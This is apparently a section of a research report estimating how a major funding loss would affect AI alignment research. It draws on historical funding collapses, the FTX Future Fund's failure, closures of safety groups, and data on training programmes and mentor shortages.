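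By the time Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, the government had spent about $2 billion on it, and the estimated total cost had more than doubled to around $11 billion. The end of the Cold War had removed the main political argument for paying that much. Senator Dave Durenberger said he would have kept funding the project if the United States had still been competing with a superpower. Most of the laboratory's roughly 2,000 employees had to find other jobs.

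Research continued because physicists had other machines. Fermilab, near Chicago, already had the world's most powerful collider, and its teams announced the discovery of the top quark in 1995. The European laboratory CERN approved its Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and many Americans joined the project. In 2012 physicists there found the Higgs boson, the last missing particle of the Standard Model. The Texas collider would have had almost three times the design energy of CERN's and was supposed to start around 2000. Its cancellation may therefore have delayed the Higgs discovery by up to ten years, though a project with such cost overruns might well have started late.

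Alignment has no facility on the scale of the Superconducting Super Collider outside the AI companies, and its equipment is easier to reuse than a partly dug tunnel. A nonprofit that closes can pass its code and data to another group. The closest parallel to losing the collider would be losing access to large amounts of computing. Researchers could turn to the companies for computing, as American physicists turned to CERN, but this could create a conflict of interest that the physicists didn't face. An alignment team that works on a company's machines may depend on the firm whose models it is trying to assess.

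### Two collapses in AI funding

AI has lost much of its funding twice, in periods that historians call AI winters. The first came in stages. In 1966 a committee advising the American government reported that computer translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and government agencies stopped funding most work on it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council and found that the field had not achieved what it had promised. Britain then stopped funding AI research at all but a few universities.

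In the United States, the Mansfield amendment of 1969 barred the Pentagon from paying for research with no direct military use, which affected AI as well as physics. The defence research agency DARPA also ended a five-year programme on speech recognition in 1976 and refused to fund the next stage.

Funding recovered in the early 1980s, when companies began buying expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Japan announced an ambitious computing project, and Britain and the United States responded with their own. The second collapse began in 1987. Cheaper general-purpose computers destroyed the market for specialised AI machines, expert systems proved costly to maintain, and DARPA cut its support. No reliable figure exists for total AI funding in either period, so the exact size of the cuts is unknown.

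Some of the most important ideas survived in small groups. During the 1970s, researchers at IBM and Carnegie Mellon University developed statistical methods for recognising speech. After DARPA resumed funding speech research in the mid-1980s, these methods became standard.

Research on neural networks, the basis of today's AI systems, took longer to recover. It lost favour after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critique in 1969, but a few people in the United States, Japan and Europe continued it. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised an efficient way to train the networks. Interest rose, then faded again. In 2004 a Canadian research institute gave modest support to a group around Hinton, and in 2012 his team won an important image recognition contest.

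These histories can't show that good ideas always survive, because historians know most about the ones that did. If an idea vanished in 1974 because its only champion left for industry, nobody has written its history. The AI winters are also an imperfect test of how funding affects research. Neural networks fell out of favour in the 1970s largely because leading scientists thought they wouldn't work, and interest in them was growing in the late 1980s while expert systems collapsed. Their success in 2012 owed much to fast graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games, largely without AI funding. But it also depended on millions of labelled images, which university AI researchers had collected with the help of grants.

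The groups that survived had some protection. Professors had tenure, IBM could fund research from its profits, and researchers in other countries had other funders. Independent alignment researchers mostly lack tenure, and those in different countries share some of the same funders. Theory could still survive in a few university departments, because it costs little and a handful of people can continue it.

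A method's survival through years of low funding may also matter less in alignment than it did for neural networks. The delay in neural networks from 1986 to 2012 mainly made AI arrive later. In the reference shock, AI companies keep spending and their models keep improving, so a safety method that survives in a small group for ten years could be ready too late to use.

### MacArthur's exit from nuclear security

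The closest match to losing a main alignment donor is the MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear security. The foundation, a large American charity, began funding work on international security in 1984. Its grants paid for research, policy advice and unofficial talks between countries with nuclear weapons. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* puts the total at $460 million over three decades and at $100 million between 2015 and 2020. When the foundation left, nuclear security stood to lose roughly half of its philanthropic funding.

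The MacArthur Foundation announced in early 2021 that it would end its nuclear security funding, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. In *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, the foundation explained that it could not see how to reach its goals in the time it had set. An outside evaluation had found no clear route to those goals, which centred on stopping the production of material for bombs, but it had not judged the wider field or the grantees' other work. The foundation therefore left because of doubts about one strategy, and organisations with different aims lost their funder too. MacArthur did not return after Russia invaded Ukraine a year later, although the invasion made nuclear risks more pressing.

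MacArthur's grantees had more warning than alignment organisations would have in the reference shock. MacArthur spent a further $30 million over three years to help the nuclear field prepare, and made its last grants in 2022. Part of this money went to what it called core organisations, to keep them going while they looked for other donors. Six of them, including the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, received grants in a round described in *$21 million to support a stronger more diverse nuclear field*. Organisations outside the core received $2.6 million in final grants. MacArthur's spending on the field fell from an average of about $17 million a year to about $10 million, and then to nothing.

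Other donors replaced only part of the lost money. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) estimated that the field would be short by about $5 million a year after 2023, even with new funders such as Longview Philanthropy, which also funds AI safety. If Toma measured the gap against the $10 million a year that MacArthur gave in its final period, new funders were replacing about half of the loss. Against MacArthur's earlier average of $17 million a year, they would have replaced about 70%, though some of that money had already gone by then.

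Toma published the estimate in June 2022. FTX collapsed that November, ending one of the largest new sources of money for reducing catastrophic risks, so the real gap may have been wider than estimated. No full count seems to exist of the programmes that closed or the people who left, so it is impossible to say how well three years of warning protected them.

Toma also argued that replacing the lost money would not be enough. Large grants that last several years let an organisation try new approaches and decide for itself how to spend the money, while small, restricted grants do not. An alignment lab that replaced one $20 million grant with 20 grants of $1 million would have the same income, but it would spend more time on applications and reports, and each donor could steer part of its research.

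Alignment's main donor would be harder to replace. One wealthy person can close a $5 million gap, and nuclear security's new funders each had to find only a few million dollars a year. At the low point of the reference shock, alignment and its neighbouring fields would be short by about $930 million a year. If new funders covered half of that, as they may have done in nuclear security, they would have to give about $465 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving gave in 2025.

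## Funding losses alignment research has already had

Alignment research has already lost funders and research groups, but nobody has studied these losses with a comparison group, so they show what can happen but not how often. The largest loss came in November 2022, when the FTX Future Fund collapsed, and small grants were scarce the following year. Between 2024 and 2026, a leading institute, a company team and a long-running fund closed, and one of the oldest research groups gave up technical work. Lack of money explains the losses of 2022 and 2023 but little of what happened later.

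### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund, which supported projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, got most of its money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX. It opened in February 2022 with about $160 million pledged across all its causes. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reports that the fund aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, and that by June it had put $132 million into 262 grants and investments. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. The fund's staff resigned the same day and warned grantees that the fund would probably not honour its commitments.

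The $160 million pledge covered AI safety along with other causes, such as pandemic preparedness. Public records name the recipients of $18.7 million in AI safety grants, and a broader estimate for February to August 2022 is about $32 million. Comparing the $18.7 million with the whole pledge would therefore greatly exaggerate how much promised money alignment researchers never received.

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, spent about $73 million on AI safety in 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which mostly made small grants to individuals and new projects, spent about $12 million between them. The Future Fund therefore supplied between 18% and 27% of what these four gave that year, depending on which of its totals is more accurate. The reference shock is about twice as deep. However, the Future Fund had existed for only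 nine months, and many people had made plans assuming it would keep growing.

Some accounts give a much larger number. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* (2022) reports that FTX gave or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations, but $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic. Anthropic kept the money and the bankruptcy estate took over the shares, so the collapse hurt researchers elsewhere far more than it hurt Anthropic.

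### What happened to the grantees

People still waiting for their money were in the most immediate trouble. According to Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*, a person familiar with the fund said it would never pay about $90 million of its promised grants, across all causes. Korbinian Kettnaker had started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October, expecting a $158,000 grant. His college gave him until January 31 to find other funding. He found none, asked the university to hold his place for the rest of the year, and left the next day. The deadline came 81 days after the bankruptcy, about as long as the typical funding gap in Tham's study of late biomedical grants.

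Grantees who had already received their money could not safely spend it. American bankruptcy law can force people to return payments they received in the 90 days before a filing, and FTX had two years to make such claims. Howcroft spoke to a lawyer who had been contacted by about a dozen recipients with grants of between $100,000 and $2 million. None of them had received a formal demand by April 2023, and many planned to wait.

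Others decided on moral grounds not to keep the money. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, set aside the full $1.25 million it had received. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) calls this an easy decision, since most of the money was unspent and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy gave ARC the same amount over two years, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that it was replacing the FTX money. Individuals had less help. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, written by a grantee with $6,000 left from a grant, concludes that the right course was to return the money to FTX's victims or donate it elsewhere.

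An organisation that had already spent its FTX grant could face a repayment claim it couldn't afford. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, had received about $4 million from FTX and spent almost all of it by November 2022. It offered the FTX estate a large part of its remaining assets, but the estate refused. In late 2024 Lightcone asked the public for about $3 million to cover the next 12 months, a need that *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* attributes to changes in the funding landscape. The estate also went to court in October 2023 for information about $6.5 million that FTX had given to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*.

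The deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, and the estate appears not to have extended it. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* advises that most grantees were then safe, unless the estate had already sued them or they had signed an agreement giving it more time. Grantees outside the United States may have to wait longer, and one in New Zealand expected to wait six years to be certain. A donor who stops giving would not expose grantees to such claims, so in one respect the FTX collapse did more damage per dollar than the reference shock would.

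Emergency money came quickly but selectively. Open Philanthropy invited applications from affected grantees in AI risk, biosecurity and community building, including those who wanted to set their FTX money aside. It aimed to answer within six weeks, and sooner in urgent cases. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, it promised to consider the value of continuity but otherwise apply its usual standard, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of applicants. Nonlinear, a small nonprofit, offered bridge funding of under $10,000 to each grantee, according to *FTX FAQ*.

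Open Philanthropy spent $753,162 of its emergency money on helping individual grantees change careers. If each received $30,000, which is only a guess, the money helped about 25 people. Some of them may have stayed in the field by moving to other work on catastrophic risks. The figure excludes rescue grants to organisations, which Open Philanthropy listed among its other grants. There seems to be no public count of the projects that ended or the researchers who left.

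### The shortage of 2023

The collapse also made grants harder to get for people who had never dealt with FTX. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and community building. Holden Karnofsky, who set the policy, promised in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (Karnofsky, 2022) to honour existing commitments and prevent serious disruption to core grantees' work. The pause ended after a month or two, but the standard for new grants stayed higher than before.

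To set that standard, Open Philanthropy ranked nearly all the grants it had made in these areas over the previous 18 months, along with some by FTX's funders, and worked out how far down the list it could afford to go. Only about 40% of its own past grant money would have qualified outright, and another 30% under certain conditions. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023), Karnofsky gave 55% as a reasonable single estimate. He expected to end more grants than usual, though with enough notice for organisations to plan.

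Yet Karnofsky also expected total spending in these areas to stay level or rise. A funder can end up supporting a smaller share of good proposals without cutting its budget. Suppose it has $100 million a year, and the good proposals it receives grow from $150 million to $250 million because another funder has disappeared and the field has grown. The share it can fund falls from 67% to 40%. Karnofsky gave the loss of another funder and the growth of the field as reasons, along with a fall in Meta's share price, on which Moskovitz's fortune partly depended.

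By July 2023 the shortage had reached the funds that made small grants. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023) reported that grantmakers were saying in private that they had for years had more money than promising people to give it to, but that this had reversed within a month or two. Lightspeed Grants, a new programme, had received far more good applications than it could pay for, and the LTFF was short of money too. Longterm Wiki gives a secondhand figure of about $450,000 a month for the LTFF's gap after FTX. That would be $5.4 million a year, about as much as the fund usually gave away.

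One commenter on the post thought FTX had helped create the shortage before it collapsed, because its easy money and the promise of more had drawn in new people and projects that kept applying after the money was gone. Freeman and Van Reenen describe the same pattern after the NIH budget stopped growing. If this is right, part of the shortage would have come whenever the Future Fund stopped expanding, even if it had remained solvent.

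Another commenter had heard from Open Philanthropy staff that their main limit was the number of people qualified to judge grants. The two explanations are compatible. In 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants with a median of $239,000, while the LTFF, whose managers worked part-time, made 135 with a median of $19,000. A small grant can take nearly as much work to assess as a large one, so a funder with few staff will tend to favour established organisations. Newcomers then have trouble getting funded even when funders have money available.

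Larger organisations looked for savings. A commenter from FAR.AI admitted that the organisation could manage its cash better and suggested moving money from accounts that paid no interest into funds that paid about 5%. A lab with $5 million in reserve would gain $250,000 a year, enough to keep one or two researchers, but organisations with smaller reserves would gain less.

### The decline of the Long-Term Future Fund

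The LTFF survived the shortage but shrank later. It gave away about $5–6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, according to Manifund. The number of grants fell from 100–200 a year to 20. For 2026, the public database lists 13 grants worth $0.69 million, while the fund's own chart shows 18 worth $1.52 million. Grants are slow to appear in the database, so the true totals may be somewhat higher, but a recording error is unlikely to explain a fall this large.

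The managers closed the fund in August 2026. They had about $3.7 million left, three times what the fund had given in all of 2025, so running out of money was not the reason. The fund could still have been short of money earlier, since some of the balance may have arrived late.

*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) gives other reasons for the fund's closure. The managers had other work they thought more valuable, and other funders had begun making similar grants. Grants to individuals, companies and work close to politics had also become a legal burden for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund, and the author had begun to avoid ideas that would cause the charity trouble.

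About three-quarters of the old fund's balance was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through the new platform Lightcone Commons. The rest was to pay for starting its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the new fund is betting that a lot of philanthropic money is about to arrive.

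In 2025, people who wanted $20,000 to try alignment research for a few months lost one of the few funders that accepted applications from strangers, even though total giving to AI safety was rising. BlueDot Impact now makes many such grants, but almost all of them date from 2026. A shortage of grantmakers willing to read small applications can therefore limit who enters the field as much as a shortage of money can, and total funding figures do not show this.

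### An institute, a company team and a change of mission

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, did much of the early academic work on risks from advanced AI. It closed in April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed administrative conflict with the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Because of the fundraising freeze, more generous donors could not have kept the institute open.

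A month later, in May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. The company had announced the team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and had promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured, over four years. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Resources were therefore part of the dispute, but OpenAI was growing fast and had the computing power, which it used for other things.

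Leike soon joined Anthropic to continue similar research, which kept a trained person in the field. The case also weakens the reference shock's assumption that in-house funding would continue, because a company may cut research it can still afford.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field, turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. It had come to believe that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it wanted governments to halt the development of more advanced AI. It did not make the change for lack of money. In 2021 it had received $15.6 million from an anonymous crypto donor and $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, which together covered more than two and a half years of its budget. As a result of the change, agent foundations, a subfield already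 in decline, lost its main research organization.

We can learn little from these three cases about what a funding cut would do. But they show that groups close and change direction in good years too, so some closures after a funding shock would have other causes.

### More papers every year

The number of AI safety papers grew very quickly in the years after FTX collapsed. The counts below come from a single search for safety-related phrases on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journals publish them. The search counts each paper once.

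| Year | AI safety papers | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | – |
| 2022 | 427 | 22% |
| 2023 | 890 | 108% |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 146% |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 74% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX collapsed, and many machine learning researchers then became interested in how language models behave and go wrong. New money followed, including £100 million for the British government taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. These changes could have hidden a large loss among the people whom FTX had funded, even if the field as a whole seemed to withstand the collapse.

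The collapse could have prevented many papers without anyone noticing. Suppose it prevented 100 papers in 2023. Without it there would have been 990 papers instead of 890, and the count would have grown by 132% instead of 108%. Nobody could have said beforehand which growth rate to expect, so nobody would have noticed that a tenth of the field's output was missing.

Some of the growth also has little to do with safety donors. In a separate search, papers on training models with human feedback, a technique that began partly as alignment research, rose from 43 in 2022 to 1,777 in 2025. Companies had adopted the technique for their products, and it became an ordinary part of machine learning. Some researchers may also have started to use the word "safety" for work they would once have called something else, such as robustness, and a count of phrases can't distinguish them from new alignment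 researchers.

Finally, the funding came back in a way that it would not in the reference shock. Open Philanthropy could rescue some grantees because it had lost only part of its wealth. If Coefficient Giving left, the field would lose both its largest donor and the funder most likely to rescue grantees. The growth after 2022 is good evidence that a field can keep expanding when it briefly loses perhaps a quarter of its outside funding, if other money arrives, but we can infer little from it about a cut of half that lasts for years.

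### How to measure what FTX grantees lost

A better test would compare people instead of yearly totals. The Future Fund approved many grants during 2022 but paid out only some of the money before November. Payment dates often depended on paperwork or a project's planned start date, which have little to do with a researcher's ability. A study could match paid and unpaid grantees who won similar amounts for similar work in the same month, then use difference-in-differences to compare their papers, jobs and later grants from 2020 to 2026.

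Many of the paid grantees lost money too, because they returned it or were afraid to spend it, so comparing them with the unpaid group would make the damage look smaller than it was. The study would therefore need a third group, people who won grants from Open Philanthropy or the LTFF in the same months and never had FTX money. It would also have to record any emergency grants, so that a grantee who lost $100,000 and received $80,000 in emergency funding did not count the same as one who received none.

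If the reviewers' scores from Open Philanthropy's emergency programme survive, a researcher could also compare applicants just above the funding cutoff with those just below it, as Jacob and Lefgren did at the NIH. This would measure what a rescue grant achieves, which is what a donor planning bridge funding most needs to know. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, would have to share its files, and the applicants' names would have to stay private.

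The main obstacle to the study may be the small number of grantees. Suppose that 80% of paid grantees and 65% of unpaid grantees were still working on alignment three years later. With 40 people in each group, the margin of error on that 15-point difference would be about 19 points, so the difference could be due to chance. With 200 in each group, the margin would fall to about 9 points and the effect would be clear. The large grants alone would not supply that many people. Howcroft interviewed a student who believed that hundreds of others at universities had received between $10,000 and $50,000, though not all of them worked on AI. The study would need responses from most of those who did, including people who have left research and have little reason to reply.

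## Training records and the time it takes to make a researcher

No one has followed the careers of FTX's grantees, but the programmes that train alignment researchers publish figures on their alumni. These give a rough idea of how fast the field could replace people it lost. A good programmer can be ready for junior research work within a few months to two years. Someone who can set a research agenda and supervise others probably needs four years or more, though nobody has measured this.

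### The size of the workforce

The latest full headcount dates from September 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety, and another 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work. The technical figure had been growing by about 21% a year. At that rate it would reach nearly 800 by the end of 2026, and it may well be higher because funding has grown so much.

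The count includes Apart Research twice, along with staff who run programmes but do no research. But commenters pointed out that it leaves out dozens of organisations, including Chinese institutes, as well as academics who work on safety without using the label. It also puts only 90 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined. Olson's planeload of company safety staff would be a few hundred, though her count may include other kinds of safety work.

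BlueDot's alumni figures are another reason to think the count is too low. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in AI safety, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. If the field had only 1,100 people, BlueDot's alumni would make up most of it, so either the field is considerably larger or BlueDot defines an AI safety job generously. About 800 technical researchers at the end of 2026 is a reasonable working figure, but the true number could be twice that.

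### From a first course to independent research

Many people start with one of BlueDot's introductory courses, which they can fit around a job. Those who want to switch careers can then apply to BlueDot for a grant, usually of $20,000 or more, and hear back in 12 days on average, according to Manifund. A training programme that applies to Coefficient Giving for funding may wait up to three months.

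The next step is often an intensive course. ARENA, which teaches machine learning for safety work, ran its latest course in London from May 25 to June 26, 2026. About 570 people applied and 26 finished. They estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks, so the course saved them about a month. One participant said its main value was the structure and motivation to do the work at all. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time alternative for people who can't leave their job or degree.

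Mentored fellowships come closer to real research. MATS, the largest with good figures, had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort and places about 120 fellows with 100 mentors per cohort. Summer fellows spent 12 weeks on a project and received housing, meals, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. The autumn cohort ran for ten weeks, ending on December 4. Its fellows received $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing, twice the summer's monthly computing budget.

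AI companies run fellowships too. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026* describes a four-month placement that pays $3,850 a week and provides about $15,000 a month for computing. Over 40% of the first cohort went on to work at Anthropic.

A doctorate takes far longer, typically about five years, and gives a student time to develop her own research programme. It often comes before the other routes. Twelve of ARENA's 26 participants already had a doctorate or were working on one, so their five weeks in London were a small part of their training. Some funding for doctorates has already stopped. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, paused its PhD fellowship in 2026 while it reassessed the programme.

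| Route | Length | Latest cohort | Direct support per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot courses | Weeks, part-time | Over 7,000 people to date | No figure |
| TARA | 14 weeks, part-time | No figure | No figure |
| ARENA | 5 weeks | 26 | No figure |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | About 120 | $27,000, plus housing and meals |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | No figure | About $29,000, plus housing and meals |
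| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | No figure | About $127,000 |
| Doctorate | About 5 years | No figure | $158,000 in the one FTX grant described above |

These amounts leave out the cost of staff, offices and mentors' time, so the full cost per person is higher.

In 2026, the whole route could take a little over nine months. ARENA opened applications on February 24, and someone who got in, applied to MATS during the course and won a place would have finished the autumn fellowship on December 4. MATS also offers some fellows more time. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building*, for instance, describes a possible extension of 6 to 12 months for people starting new organisations, which would bring the total to 15 to 21 months.

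Even then, not everyone can work independently. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and some said a three-month project was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Two years is therefore a fair estimate of how long it takes new funding to produce an independent researcher, if that person starts with strong technical skills. Many people will take longer or drop out.

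Coefficient supports most of the training programmes outside the companies. It gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years in 2025, and in September 2026 it transferred its career grants programme to BlueDot. ARENA and MATS also thank Coefficient for its support. If Coefficient stopped funding them, all of these programmes would have to look for money at the same time, while Anthropic could keep running its own.

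Training programmes would not need much money, however. At $27,000 each, stipends and computing for 120 MATS fellows come to about $3.2 million, or 0.3% of the yearly shortfall at the bottom of the reference shock. The remaining donors could keep the best programmes open, but finding jobs for the people who finished would be harder.

### What happens to the alumni

MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. This is the most useful retention figure available, but it comes from MATS itself and covers a broader field than alignment.

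Non-response could distort such figures. MATS's alumni survey of late 2025 had 123 respondents, out of at most 446 people MATS had trained by then, and alumni who have left the field have less reason to answer. If 80% of the respondents were still in AI safety but only half of the other 323 alumni were, the true share would be 58%.

MATS recognises the problem and treats the results as an upper bound. Its analysis is also inconsistent, because the table implies that about 95% of respondents worked at AI safety organisations, while the text gives a range of 50% to over 80%.

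ARENA avoids this problem by surveying every participant, but it does so on the last day of the course, when nobody has had time to leave the field. Six of the 26 had secured full-time AI safety jobs, all before the course began. Another six were applying for particular jobs, and two of those applications had come about through the course. For the January 2026 course, ARENA reported that four of 29 participants were in a hiring process and 24 others were applying for jobs or planning to.

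Some trainees would have found another way into the field, so a cut to training would lose only the others. 80,000 Hours gives the example that if BlueDot made each of its nearly 1,000 alumni working in the field 10% more likely to join, it would deserve credit for about 100 careers. In an earlier MATS survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That suggests a larger effect, but "possibly" can mean even a small chance, and people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done.

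Past retention rates may not hold either, because the number of trainees has grown so much. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support newcomers, estimate that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. A field of 800 people that grows by 21% in a year adds about 170 posts, and also has to replace some people who leave. Even if the field is twice as large and some people complete two fellowships, there are far more fellows than openings. The reference shock could therefore halve the number of trainees without leaving junior posts empty. But the field would have fewer people to choose from, and would probably lose some excellent ones.

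### Why mentors limit the pipeline

Organisations have plenty of junior applicants and too few people to supervise them. The people MATS interviewed said that each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision and rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, has written that much of what a new researcher needs to learn is hard to write down and has to come from working with a mentor.

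High pay has not solved the problem. Beth Barnes runs METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) reports that she told Business Insider in August 2026 that METR could raise the money it needed but could not find enough people. METR had 35 staff and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

If people are scarcer than money, the first cuts may do little harm, because organisations were struggling to spend that money well. But the reference shock removes half of the money, and much of the rest pays mentors' salaries. Losses accumulate once mentors start to leave.

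Suppose 100 mentors each train two people a year, which is close to the ratio at MATS if it runs two cohorts a year. If 30 mentors leave, the number of new entrants falls from 200 a year to 140. If the field starts preparing 30 replacements immediately and each needs four years, it loses 240 entrants before it has 100 mentors again.

In the reference shock, organisations probably couldn't start training replacements so soon. If the mentors leave at the end of year one and their replacements start training at the end of year four, when funding begins to recover, the new mentors are ready at the end of year eight. By then the field has lost 420 entrants. If organisations wait until funding has fully recovered, at the end of year six, the new mentors are ready at the end of year ten and the loss is 540 entrants.

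The field would also have to deliberately replace the mentors it lost, because new mentors come from earlier cohorts of trainees. In a simple example, 5% of mentors normally leave each year and one entrant in 40 becomes a mentor after four years. With 100 mentors, five leave and five arrive each year, so the number is stable. After a sudden drop to 70, the number rises to about 76 over four years as people who began training before the cut become mentors. It then settles at about 75 because the cohorts that began after the cut are smaller. To get back to 100, the field would have to promote a larger share of its trainees or bring in experienced people from elsewhere.

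The four-year figure is an assumption, and some people are much faster. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded organisations or companies. One of these, Apollo Research, was founded in 2023, only two years after MATS began. Senior people from other fields can skip much of the training. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists a placement at Anthropic of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, and a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Such people already know how to run a team but may still need time to learn which alignment problems are worth working on.

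Assuming a 30% loss of mentors may also be too pessimistic, because many MATS mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and would keep their jobs in the reference shock. The remaining 70 mentors could also take on more people. If they trained almost three each, the field would still have 200 entrants a year, but each entrant would get less attention and fewer might become good enough to lead.

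### AI tools and the demand for juniors

AI tools could make this shortage matter less by helping newcomers learn faster or by doing the work that newcomers now do. So far, the evidence that these tools are changing whom organisations want to hire is stronger than the evidence that they are shortening training.

In early 2026, ARENA's participants estimated that learning its material alone would take 9.4 weeks. That summer, a second group estimated 9.6 weeks. The estimate for interpretability fell from 3.2 weeks to 2.4, but the estimate for basic neural networks rose from 1.6 to 2.6. If better AI tools were quickly replacing courses, the total should have fallen. This evidence is weak, though, because both groups were small and the second had fewer software engineers.

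Hiring managers expect a bigger change. They told MATS that senior engineers get more out of AI coding tools because they notice badly designed code, while juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. Most organisations still wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an existing agenda, but they expected to need fewer juniors for this work within two to five years, and more people who could choose good problems and direct AI systems. These forecasts come from 23 interviews, and nobody has checked how accurate an earlier round of forecasts from 2024 was.

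People who work on training disagree about how much effort to put into beginners. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one person argued that programmes should already be putting in less, because AI may outperform human researchers before the beginners are ready. Another replied that newcomers don't need five years of research experience to be useful, especially when AI models can fill gaps in their knowledge, and that most of the good that people do in AI safety doesn't come from their research.

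AI tools can already save some of the time experienced people spend selecting applicants. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS used language models to screen out weak applications and score the rest, which left about 600 candidates for mentors to consider. Supervision is harder to automate because a mentor has to judge whether a project is worth doing and teach someone else to make that judgement.

If the hiring managers are right, a cut that removes mostly juniors would do less damage to research output in 2028 than it would have in 2024, while losing a senior researcher would do more. An organisation short of money would then have good reason to dismiss its juniors and pay for AI tools instead. It could keep publishing papers for several years, but it would have nobody to promote when its senior researchers left.

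## Tracing techniques in use back to the research behind them

A funding cut does the most harm if it leaves AI developers without safety techniques they would otherwise have had. Nobody can observe a technique that was never invented, but researchers can start from something in use and look for the funded work it relied on, a method called backward tracing. Medical economists have used it to study how much new drugs depend on public grants, and others have used it to estimate how long research takes to reach patients. Four alignment techniques now in use each reached a public model between three months and five and a half years after the first paper on it. Companies did most of the work on all four.

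### Drugs and the grants behind them

In 2025 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Matthew Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat asked what would have happened to new drugs if the NIH had been 40% smaller. Using review scores for grants from 1980 to 2007, they labelled the worst-scoring 40% "at risk", because a smaller NIH would probably not have funded them. They looked for links to NIH research in the patents on 557 drugs that American regulators approved between 2000 and 2023. The counts below come from MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* and Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025).

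| Link in the drug's patents | Drugs linked to any NIH grant | Drugs linked to an at-risk grant |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the grant | 40 | 14 |
| Cites a paper the grant funded | 331 | 286 |
| At least a quarter of citations are to at-risk research | – | 65 |

The counts of 14 and 286 differ so much because a patent acknowledges a grant only if the invention came from the funded project. More often, a university lab publishes a finding about a disease and a company later uses it to design a drug. The company's patent then cites the paper but has no grant to acknowledge. Sampat reports in *Taking Stock* that 8% of NIH grants lead directly to a patent, while 31% produce papers that a company's patent cites.

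The larger count is also high because it includes any drug whose patents cite at least one at-risk paper. Suppose a drug's patents cite four NIH-funded papers at random, and 40% of all such papers come from at-risk grants. The chance that at least one of the four is at risk is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. The actual share was 86% (286 of 331 drugs). A drug may have depended on only one of the papers its patents cite, or on none.

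So a citation doesn't prove that the drug needed the grant. Patents cite papers for many reasons, including general background, and another lab or funder might have produced the same finding. Azoulay and his co-authors accept this, which is why they also counted the 65 drugs, or 12%, for which at least a quarter of the citations were to at-risk research. But that threshold is arbitrary, and one crucial paper can matter more than 20 others.

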